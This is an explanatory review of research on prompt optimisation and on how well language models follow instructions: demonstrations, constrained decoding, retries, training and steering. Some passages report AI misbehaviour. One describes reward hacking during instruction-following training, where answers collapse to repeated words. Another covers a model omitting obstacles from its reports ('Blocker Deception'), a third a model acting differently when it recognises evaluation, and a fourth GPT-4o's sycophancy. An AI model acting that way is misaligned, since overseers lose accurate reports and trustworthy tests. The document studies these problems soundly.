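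If a cheap target model follows instructions poorly, the extra items it needs could use up the saving. Under the cost model, a rule that the cheap model follows 30% of the time and the expensive one 90% needs about nine times as many items on the cheap model. The cheap searches still produced good results in most of the tests, possibly because they tended to produce longer and more explicit prompts, with more direct commands and prohibitions. An instruction explicit enough for a weak model may be easy for a stronger one to follow.

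Developers may also need to retest their prompts when no new release has been announced. Yang and Li ran the same 931-character prompt on the same science questions 48 hours apart, and accuracy dropped from about 87% to 65%. They attribute the drop to a temporary change in how the provider ran the model, because later checks reproduced the earlier behaviour. If an optimiser had been running at that time, the drop could have been mistaken for an effect of its latest edit.

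### Adherence and search cost in one study

No published study appears to vary how well a target model follows instructions and measure how many rollouts a search then needs. The closest result on adherence comes from *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), which tests a compiler that rewrites a stack of instructions for the target model. With 20 instructions, GPT-5-mini followed 20.4% of them in their original form and 32.2% after rewriting. Just reordering or expanding them made almost no difference. A Gemini model rose from 45.3% to 50.3%, while a Claude Sonnet model fell from 62.7% to 56.0%, though the fall was not statistically robust.

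If the cost model held, GPT-5-mini's improvement would cut the number of items needed to detect a useful rule by about 60%. This figure is calculated from follow rates rather than observed. Ma and colleagues claimed that strict following speeds up optimisation, and they tested the claim by showing the target model how to carry out its instructions. To measure the effect directly, one could run the same optimiser on the same task with and without this help, log how well the target follows each candidate prompt, and count the rollouts each search needs to reach a fixed score on new items.

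## Showing the model how to follow the prompt

A target model that ignores an instruction might follow it if the prompt also contains an example of the instruction being carried out. Ma and colleagues built an optimiser around this idea, Automatic Behavior Optimization (ABO), which adds such an example to every prompt to try to make the target obey. Han and Kim instead scored violations as zero, which only steers a search away from prompts that the target disobeys.

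### How Automatic Behavior Optimization works

GPT-4 did all the writing, and the target models were again Llama-2-70B-chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes prompts that divide the task into numbered steps.
2. GPT-4 writes a demonstration of each prompt, using a sample question.
3. The target answers the training questions. GPT-4 reads some of the errors, identifies the step at which the target failed, and suggests three ways to break that step into smaller ones.
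4. GPT-4 rewrites the prompt with the smaller steps and updates the demonstration to match.

The third step is easier for GPT-4 than explaining why the prompt led to the errors, as it has to do in APO, which encourages guessing. Under ABO, the target model's answer goes through the steps one by one, so GPT-4 can look for the first line that contains a mistake.

In one example, Llama-2 had to count three bananas, three plums, three apples, a grape and a peach. The prompt told it to note the quantity of each item and then "sum all the quantities together". Llama-2 listed every quantity correctly but added 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 and got 10 instead of 11. GPT-4 correctly traced the error to the addition step. The new prompt told Llama-2 to start at zero and add each quantity to a running total, and the new demonstration did this line by line ("0 + 1 = 1", "1 + 5 = 6"). Llama-2 then answered 11. Accuracy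 on the test questions rose from 42.5% with the old prompt to 86% with the new one.

### Results on four tasks

Besides object counting and navigation, Ma and colleagues used a sarcasm task (picking the sarcastic statement from two) and a question selection task (picking the question that a short answer fits). The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The "plain prompt" only asks the model to think step by step, and the three worked examples are ordinary ones written by people.

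| Target model | Prompt | Object counting | Navigation | Sarcasm | Question selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | Plain prompt | 42.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 | 69.5 |
| | Three worked examples | 50.5 | 72.0 | 54.7 | 71.5 |
| | Best APO prompt | 45.5 | 66.0 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| | ABO, starting prompts | 48.5 | 61.0 | 59.4 | 70.5 |
| | ABO, after one round | 86.0 | 84.5 | 81.1 | 78.5 |
| | ABO, after two rounds | 88.5 | 89.0 | 79.3 | 81.0 |
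| | ABO, demonstration removed | 38.5 | 62.5 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Plain prompt | 69.5 | 58.0 | 70.8 | 79.5 |
| | Three worked examples | 98.5 | 92.5 | 64.2 | 86.0 |
| | Best APO prompt | 75.5 | 73.5 | 73.6 | 81.5 |
| | ABO, starting prompts | 89.5 | 81.0 | 69.7 | 74.0 |
| | ABO, after one round | 93.5 | 96.5 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| | ABO, after two rounds | 97.5 | 98.5 | 76.4 | 90.5 |
| | ABO, demonstration removed | 43.0 | 64.0 | 54.7 | 70.0 |

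With Llama-2, one round of ABO beat every alternative on all four tasks. The results for GPT-3.5 are less one-sided. On object counting, three ordinary worked examples scored 98.5% without any search, slightly more than ABO after two rounds. The second-round declines on the sarcasm task are only two and four questions out of 106, so they may be due to chance.

To test the role of the demonstration, Ma and colleagues removed it from the best ABO prompts. Instead, they told the target model, both in the system prompt and before the question, to strictly follow every detail of the instruction. Accuracy fell on every task with both models. In six of the eight cases it fell below the plain prompt's accuracy, so the optimised steps were mostly useless without the demonstration.

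### Better adherence or a better example?

Ma and colleagues conclude from these results that ensuring the model strictly follows the prompt can make prompt optimisation much more efficient. Their best evidence comes from the starting prompts, which also contained demonstrations but, with Llama-2, did little better than the plain prompt on object counting and worse on navigation. A demonstration alone was therefore not enough, and the large gains came only after GPT-4 had refined the steps.

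The speed of the improvement also supports them. On object counting with Llama-2, ABO reached 86.0% in one round, while the best prompt from the APO experiments, which included full ten-round searches, scored 45.5%. This fits the cost model, in which higher adherence reduces the work a search requires.

However, each revision changed the demonstration as well as the instructions. In the counting example, the old demonstration added seven numbers in one line, while the new one kept a running total. Llama-2 may have copied the better method from the new demonstration, and might have done so even without the written steps. With GPT-3.5 on object counting, the starting prompts already scored 20 points above the plain prompt, and two rounds of ABO added only eight more.

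Removing the demonstration doesn't settle the question, because it also removes a worked solution. In the best object-counting prompt for Llama-2, the written steps tell the model to count the objects, keep track, and then "sum up all the individual counts". Only the demonstration shows it how to add one object at a time. It counts the garlic as one and the potato as two, skips the trombone, and counts the yam as three. Without the demonstration, Llama-2 could have followed the written steps exactly and still failed at the long addition that had caused the original errors.

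The target model may also have stopped showing its reasoning. In the insertion experiment, GPT-3.5 often returned only the JSON object the prompt asked for. If it did the same here, it left out the step-by-step reasoning that the plain prompt encourages, which could explain why it scored 43.0% on object counting instead of 69.5%. A demonstration shows that the answer should include the reasoning, but a sentence saying so might have worked too.

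Following a prompt strictly does not always produce the right answer. The best navigation prompt for Llama-2 records the position as a single number, adding steps forward or to the right and subtracting steps backward or to the left. Two steps forward and two to the left therefore give zero, which wrongly indicates a return to the start. Llama-2 still scored 89.0% with this prompt, probably because such errors are rare and one number is easier to track than two.

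Ma and colleagues did not measure adherence in any of these tests or count how many rollouts each method needed to reach a given score. Their results show that adding demonstrations and refining them works very well on weak models. It is still unknown whether this works by making the target model follow instructions.

### An experiment that would separate the two

To answer it, one could start with a prompt whose written steps contain the whole procedure, including the running total, and test six versions on the same questions:

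| Version | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Instructions alone | the baseline |
| Instructions and neutral text as long as the demonstration | the effect of length |
| Instructions and a demonstration that follows them | the combined effect |
| The same demonstration without the instructions | teaching by example |
| Instructions and a correct solution by a different method | a solution that does not model adherence |
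| Instructions and a demonstration of numbered steps on an unrelated task, such as sorting words | adherence without a solution |

A program could check each answer for a list of items, a running total with one line per item, and the correct result. If demonstrations work by improving adherence, the unrelated demonstration should raise both adherence and accuracy. If they work by teaching a method, the demonstration without instructions should do about as well as the demonstration with instructions, and the unrelated demonstration should have little effect. Testing all six versions on 200 questions would take 1,200 rollouts per model.

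Adding examples makes a prompt much longer, so tests of their effect need a control for length. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, replaced the examples in a prompt with random text of the same length. In Llama 3.3 70B, the random text changed the model's internal state 79% as much as real examples did. Ovcharov used the control to study these internal changes, but a test of whether the model follows the prompt would have to compare its answers.

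Testing the efficiency claim takes two full searches. One could include the unrelated demonstration and the other neutral text. Neither text would contain a worked solution to the task, so a worked solution could not explain any saving in rollouts.

In *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested the examples-only condition that Ma and colleagues left out. They used a prompt that APO had written for choosing the correct order of adjectives. APO is meant to write general instructions, but it had also copied several training questions into this prompt, with explanations of their answers. The full prompt scored 84.5%, the copied examples alone scored 80.5%, and the rest of the prompt scored 71.0%. So on this task, most of the benefit did not depend on the model following the written rules.

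### Examples against instructions

Wan and colleagues also compared the two approaches more widely, on over 20 reasoning tasks. They collected answers that the target model had got right and searched for the combination of three that worked best as examples. Optimising the instructions and optimising the examples each took 32 evaluations on the validation data. The average scores, in per cent, were:

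| Prompt | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Starting instruction, no examples | 60.3 | 75.1 |
| Instruction optimised with APO, no examples | 68.1 | 80.4 |
| Starting instruction, optimised examples | 72.9 | 82.4 |
| Both optimised | 77.3 | 84.5 |

Good examples helped more than good instructions, and using both helped most. This makes ABO's lead over APO less impressive, because Ma and colleagues compared prompts that had a demonstration with APO prompts that were mostly instructions. Adding optimised examples to APO's prompts raised PaLM 2's average by nine points, even though the examples weren't specially made to follow the instructions.

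Examples can even raise the score by making the model ignore an instruction. On the sarcasm task, the instruction was to "move forward in stages", but the selected examples gave the answer directly. The model copied the examples and skipped the stages, and accuracy rose from 73% to 87%. A developer who needs the model to follow a rule should therefore check that every example follows it, especially if an optimiser such as MIPROv2 chose them.

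These models are old, and instructions have since become more effective relative to examples. GEPA writes long instructions and uses no examples. In its original tests, it did better than MIPROv2 on GPT-4.1 Mini. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) also reports a higher average score across six tasks for GEPA (61.1) than for MIPROv2 (56.9).

Chen's own method, demonstration-conditioned prompt search, instead shows a few random training examples to the model that writes the prompts. It tests each new prompt on a fixed set of validation questions and keeps the best, with no step for reflecting on errors. The target model receives only the finished prompt, which contains no examples unless the writing model copied them.

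This simple procedure averaged 61.1 on GPT-4.1 Mini, the same as GEPA, with 55% fewer rollouts. Scores on individual tests differed more. GEPA scored six points higher on HotpotQA and almost five higher on a mathematics test, while Chen's method scored four points higher on the privacy test PUPA and five higher on HoVer, which tests whether a model can check claims against several documents. Chen's HoVer score came from a second run with 7,068 rollouts. The first run, with 620, scored only 45.7, which would have lowered the method's average to 59.6. Most of the results are also from single runs, so the comparison is rough.

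Chen's prompts were much shorter than GEPA's, at 591 tokens against 2,105 on HotpotQA and 270 against 1,180 on PUPA. For one step of the PUPA system, Chen's method produced a single general rule about removing private information, while GEPA had accumulated a long list of special cases. Fewer rules should be easier to follow, which may partly explain the better score, but Chen did not measure how well the model followed the prompts. Chen prefers another possible explanation, that the model followed GEPA's rules but the rules did not suit the test questions.

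### Do small models need simpler prompts?

ABO makes each step easier but usually adds steps, while Chen's method keeps the whole prompt short. Evidence on which of these helps a weak model more comes indirectly from Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PMPO*. Their method scores a prompt by how probable the target model finds the correct answer, so the target does not have to write out an answer during the search. They optimised navigation prompts for five models and tried each prompt on all five. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

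| Target model | Its own prompt | Prompt from Qwen2.5 0.5B | Prompt from Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 58.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 77.2 | 61.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0 | 70.8 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.0 | 97.2 | 98.0 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that prompts made for large models often fail on small ones, which struggle with complex or wordy instructions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did lose almost 19 points with the large model's prompt, but it also lost 16 with the smallest model's prompt, so complexity cannot be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 8B did better with the large model's prompt than with its own. The smallest model was close to guessing between the task's two possible answers, and no prompt helped it much.

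When a small model rewrites the prompts, PMPO gives it a simpler, shorter set of directions. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether simplifying the final prompt improves adherence. For a developer with a weak target model, the safest reading is that the prompt should suit that particular model, and that "simple" can mean easier steps as well as fewer words.

### Do demonstrations still help current models?

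Newer models have had far more training in following instructions, so they may need examples less. *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, found that instruction-trained models gained little or nothing from examples, while models without this training often gained a lot.

One example can still greatly improve a weak model's score. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four categories and "respond with only the category name". Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 out of 1 without examples and 0.86 with one. Dwivedi and Soni think it could already recognise the categories but needed an example of the format. If so, the example improved its adherence to the prompt. Two stronger models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash Lite, improved only slightly, and their gains could be due to chance.

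Llama 3.3 70B did much worse with examples, its score falling from 0.91 to 0.64 with two. The scoring method may explain part of this drop. Answers stopped after 20 tokens, and the program accepted the first category name it found, so an answer that began by describing an article about "world" markets could get the wrong label. Ovcharov also tested this model, on news topics and court cases, and found drops of only one to three points, none statistically significant.

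Worked examples can lower the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five small and medium-sized reasoning models high-quality solutions to problems similar to the one they had to solve. One example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. Sometimes the models treated a similar-looking example as the same problem and copied its steps. In other cases they missed the general strategy the example was meant to teach.

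Wang and colleagues got better results by turning the examples into instructions. Their method has the model compare the example with the new problem and write down which strategies carry over. As in Chen's method, the example informs the guidance, but the model doesn't see it while solving the problem. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, rose from 34% to 48% on AIME this way, and the reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points.

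In later studies of stronger models, the benefit of examples depended on what they added to the prompt. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5 had to predict which of two research ideas would work better. Adding three examples changed its accuracy by less than one point at every level of reasoning effort. By contrast, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports large gains for GPT-6.1-Terra, which exceeded 80% with 32 examples on a task about tracking positions in a network of words. But the model's reasoning mode was off, and it had to learn the task from the examples because the prompt contained little more than the instruction "complete the pattern".

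A current reasoning model probably doesn't need a demonstration to add up fruit, because it can keep a running total as it reasons. A demonstration could still help with a vaguely worded rule, such as "challenge the user gently", by showing what counts as a gentle challenge. None of these studies tested that, or measured whether a demonstration makes a current reasoning model follow a long optimised prompt more closely.

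## When control needs more than a prompt

Rewording an instruction or adding a demonstration changes only what the target model reads, so the model can still produce output that doesn't follow the instruction. A developer can also restrict what the model can produce, check its output and try again, divide the work among several calls, or change the model itself.

| Means | What it guarantees | Main cost | Rules it can reach |
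|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | every finished output has the required form | control over token selection; sometimes accuracy | rules that a grammar can express |
| Checks with retries | every delivered output has passed the check | extra calls; some requests never pass | rules that a program or judge can test |
| Several smaller calls | nothing | more calls and repeated context | rules tied to one part or step |
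| Training | nothing | access to the weights, data and computing power | behaviour that a reward can score |
| Steering | nothing | access to the model's internals; sometimes fluency | general traits, such as tone |

### Permitting only valid output

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one. Constrained decoding adds a filter to this step. The software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, rules out the others, and scales up the remaining probabilities:

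$$q(t\mid s)=\frac{p(t\mid s)}{\sum_{u\in V(s)}p(u\mid s)}\qquad\text{for } t\in V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $p$ the model's own probability, and $V(s)$ the set of permitted tokens. Developers usually define valid output with a schema, which lists the fields of a JSON object and the values each may hold. For Ma and colleagues' navigation task, a schema could allow only "A" or "B" as the answer. That would have stopped Llama-2 from opening with "Alright, let's navigate!", but it could still have chosen the wrong letter.

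A schema could enforce the bare JSON object and the 20-word cap that Han and Kim's HotpotQA prompt requires. A new schema for each question could also restrict citations to titles that appear in the input. But a schema could not ensure that the cited paragraphs support the answer, or that the model writes "UNANSWERABLE" only when it should. Its guarantee also covers only finished outputs, so a token limit can still cut the JSON object short.

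Tact is even harder to enforce with a grammar. A grammar divides texts into valid and invalid ones, but whether "Are you sure?" is tactful depends on what the user has just said. A schema could require the career agent to include a "challenge" field in every reply, but the model could fill it with a question that doesn't challenge the user, such as "Does that sound good to you?"

Filtering one token at a time can also distort the content. Suppose the schema permits only "Norway" and "Sweden". The model gives 80% to the token "Nor", because its most likely answer begins "Normally, I would say Sweden", and 20% to "Swe". The filter permits both. Once the software has picked "Nor", only "way" can follow, although the model gave it a probability of only 1%. The output is therefore "Norway" 80% of the time, even though the model assigns "Sweden" about 25 times the probability of "Norway".

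The problem is smaller when the prompt already asks for the permitted format, because the model then assigns little probability to invalid openings. This may partly explain why Nguyen and colleagues found no harm from enforcement when they held the prompt and expected format constant.

### Checking the output and trying again

A program can also let the model write freely, test the result and call the model again if the test fails. If each attempt passes with probability $a$, independently of the others, the chance of success within $r$ attempts is $1-(1-a)^r$. With no limit on attempts, the average number needed is $1/a$.

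In Eliav's test, Claude Sonnet 5 followed all 40 rules in 23.8% of essays. At that rate, five attempts would produce at least one perfect essay 74% of the time, and retrying until one passed would take about four attempts on average. With 80 rules, none of its 160 essays was perfect. The highest true rate reasonably consistent with that result is about 1.9%, and even then a perfect essay would take more than 50 attempts on average. Retrying is therefore practical for a rule the model usually follows, but not for a long list it almost never follows in full.

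In practice, attempts at the same request are not independent, so if the request makes a rule hard to follow, the next attempt will probably fail too. Describing the violation to the model, much like Shin's mid-session correction, may help more than repeating the call.

The results also depend on the checker. For rules about content or manner, the checker is usually another language model, which also makes mistakes. Suppose a model breaks such a rule in 10% of its answers, and the checker accepts every good answer but also 58% of the bad ones, the same share of bad answers that Goldstein and colleagues' judge accepted. Retrying each rejected answer would lower the violation rate only from 10% to about 6%.

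Rules about procedure need a check before the model acts, because a program can ask for a second draft of a summary but can't take back a sent email. The program can refuse a tool call that breaks the rule, or the developer can leave the tool out, as Shin did with the batch tool.

### Dividing the prompt

Splitting a prompt gives each call fewer rules to follow. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all of Eliav's rules in 93.8% of essays when given only ten. Suppose a developer can divide 40 rules evenly among four sections of a document, with a separate call for each. If the model does as well on each section as on those essays, and the calls are independent, all four sections will follow their rules 77% of the time, compared with 24% for a single call.

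Checking the output of each call improves this further, because only the failed sections have to be generated again. Getting four correct sections would take an average of about 4.3 short calls, which together produce little more text than one document. Retrying the undivided prompt until it succeeded would take about four whole documents.

Weak models should benefit most from separate calls, because each call would leave out the constraints on other parts of the document, and those constraints lowered weak models' scores most in LIFT-Bench. However, Goldstein and colleagues did not test separate calls, and the sections might not fit together if each is written without access to the others.

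Many rules cannot be split between calls because they apply to the whole text, such as "Use the word 'carbon' exactly twice in the report" or a requirement for a consistent tone. A developer can give such rules to a final editing call, but its edits may break what the earlier calls got right. For the career agent, one call could decide whether the user has overlooked a serious difficulty, and a second could write the challenge. The model would then make that decision without having to follow a dozen other instructions at the same time, although the tact of the reply would still depend on the model.

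### Training on instructions that a program can check

Companies that train models can use the programs that check verifiable instructions as a source of rewards. Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, introduced both IFBench and a training set for this purpose, IFTrain. Its prompts are requests from real chatbot conversations with constraints added. Training then repeats four steps:

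1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, for example 1 if it meets the constraints and 0 if it does not.
3. The training software compares each reward with the average for that prompt.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

GRPO, the method that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA, measures the difference in the third step as

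$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. If three of eight answers comply, each of them gets about +1.3 and each of the others about −0.8. If none complies, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Training of this kind can make an occasional behaviour reliable, but it has trouble starting from a behaviour that never occurs.

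Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 180 steps on IFTrain and, separately, on their own set, LIFT-Train. The table gives scores in per cent. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are outside tests that include requirements a simple program cannot check.

| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
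| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Whether the gains extend to unseen kinds of instruction depends on how different the new kinds are. Pyatkin and colleagues kept IFBench's constraint types out of IFTrain, so the 16-point gain on IFBench is real generalisation. But the new types resemble the old ones in that a program can check all of them, and the gain disappeared on the outside tests.

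The last two rows suggest that neither training set helped much beyond the kind of task it was built for. Goldstein and colleagues read them as a loss from IFTrain and a small improvement from LIFT-Train, but the differences are under two points on tests of roughly 1,000 to 1,600 prompts, where chance error alone is about one point. LIFT-Train raised scores by 40 points on LIFT-Bench but by less than one point on IFBench. Some of the 40-point gain may also come from learning what the judge accepts, since the training reward and the benchmark use the same scoring.

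Training did carry over to new arrangements of familiar constraints. Goldstein and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-32B only on documents with an outline, where most constraints apply to a single section. Its score on tasks without an outline rose from 60.4% to 80.5%, about two thirds of the gain from training on both kinds of document.

### When the reward leaves out the task

During training on IFTrain, the reward reached its maximum while the answers got shorter. The median length on a separate set of prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. Some high-scoring answers contained only the words the constraints required, and later ones included empty headings and long repetitions of a single phrase.

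This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. If the request is for a letter that contains "tournament" three times, and the reward depends only on how often the word appears, "tournament tournament tournament" gets the full reward. Pyatkin and colleagues had noticed this problem and added a second model that rates the general quality of answers. Goldstein and colleagues say their comparison run used only verifiable constraints, so it may not represent training that includes the second model.

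LIFT-Train also rewards answers for including the required content in each section, and its answers did not collapse. A version without outlines, which looks much more like IFTrain, also trained normally. This supports the explanation that rewarding content prevented the collapse, although the two sets still differed in topic.

Similarly, an optimiser that scores prompts only on adherence might find one that makes the target model satisfy every checkable rule but neglect the task, which is the reverse of what Han and Kim observed.

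### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering

Training changes the model more deeply than a prompt does, but it doesn't always produce a better result. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, GEPA's prompts beat GRPO on average, although GRPO won on competition mathematics. GEPA probably did better overall partly because its reflecting model had access to error messages and reasoning, whereas GRPO received only a number for each answer. On the mathematics problems, the model may have needed more training rather than better instructions.

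Steering changes neither the prompt nor the weights. It adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally while processing text:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation at some layer, $v$ is a direction associated with a trait, and $\alpha$ sets how far the activation is moved along $v$. A researcher can find $v$ by averaging the activations on texts with the trait and subtracting the average on texts without it. The text doesn't change noticeably if $\alpha$ is too small, and it degenerates if $\alpha$ is too large.

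*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on two small Gemma 2 models, which had to work a given concept into their answers while still responding sensibly to a request. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and most of the steering methods did worse than both. The models are old, and most models readily follow an instruction to mention a concept. The ranking could be different for rules that conflict with a trained habit, and those are the rules for which a developer would most want an alternative to prompting.

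A steering vector could in principle make an agent less effusive, which no grammar can do. But the vector pushes in the same direction at every turn, while "challenge the user gently" requires judging when to challenge, and a prompt can at least state when the agent should do so.

### Companies' own rules

The companies that build the models can use all of these methods, yet their models still break the companies' published rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six companies against behaviour specifications, which are documents describing how a company's models should act. It used 46 statements from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from Google. For each statement, a language model wrote test prompts, the tested model answered 20 of them, and a judge model decided whether each answer complied.

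The main measure, three-way consistency, tests whether a company's model follows the company's own specification, as judged by the company's own model. This is a low bar, and Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%.

Ahmed and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that would produce a mix of compliant and non-compliant answers, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. They also developed the prompts using GPT-4.1's responses, which may have put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The companies' scores are hard to compare because each company's models were tested on different rules. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot, so its low score is weak evidence of how well Google trained Gemini to follow rules written for it. All the models date from 2024 and 2025.

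Results for individual statements in OpenAI's specification are more informative. One statement calls for rational optimism, but GPT-4.1 gave unrealistic guarantees to a student who had failed an exam. It did much better on a rule that refusals should be brief and not preachy, where most other companies' models scored poorly. Those companies had no reason to train their models to follow OpenAI's preferred style, so the low scores reflect different training more than disobedience.

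Sometimes the rule was flawed. Under OpenAI's statement on imminent harm, the model was supposed to help prevent the harm but give only generic advice. The judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Using this verdict as the score for an optimiser or a training run would make the model less useful in an emergency.

Training can also move a model away from its written rules. Ahmed and colleagues point to an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification. OpenAI attributed the change to how it had weighted different feedback signals. Developers who had built on GPT-4o would have seen its behaviour change even if they hadn't changed their prompts.

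### A case where instructions worked

Prompts can still correct a habit that training has left in a model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions added in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays from the system card that the models otherwise performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations.

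This rule probably has several advantages over "challenge the user gently". The model already knows about the obstacle, so it needs no new information or ability. It mainly has to apply the rule when it reports its work, and mentioning a missing file rarely conflicts with the rest of the task. OpenAI also had tests for the omission, so it could check whether the instructions made a difference.

Some omissions remain even after a substantial reduction. The instructions are also part of Codex rather than the models, so a developer who uses GPT-6.2 Astra in other software would have to add similar instructions and measure their effect there.

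### What a rule in a prompt tells a developer

Eliav describes engineers who let a system prompt grow from 30 instructions to 160, including safety instructions, and assume that the model will follow them all as long as each one is clear. A safety or character rule shows what the prompt's author wanted, gives the model the information it needs to comply, and may make compliance more likely. It does not show how often the model complies, or whether compliance will continue after someone adds 20 more rules or changes the model.

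A model may follow a rule in its prompt for reasons unrelated to the rule. For example, a model told not to explain how to build a bomb may refuse because of its training, and would refuse just as often without the rule. The developer might discover this only after switching to a model with weaker safety training. Running the same cases with and without the rule shows whether the rule affects the model's behaviour.

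The test cases need to include the situations the rule covers. A thousand ordinary conversations reveal little about a rule for users in crisis if none of the users is in crisis. Tests can also make a model look better than it is if it behaves better when it recognises them. Mowshowitz reports from the system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did.

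Even a perfect test record allows only a limited conclusion. If a model breaks a rule in none of $n$ independent, representative tests, the 95% upper limit on its true violation rate is roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Even if a model passes 300 out of 300 tests of a rule against revealing private data, its true leak rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a service with 10,000 such conversations a day would leak data in about 100 of them. If even one leak is unacceptable, the developer should keep the data out of the model's input.
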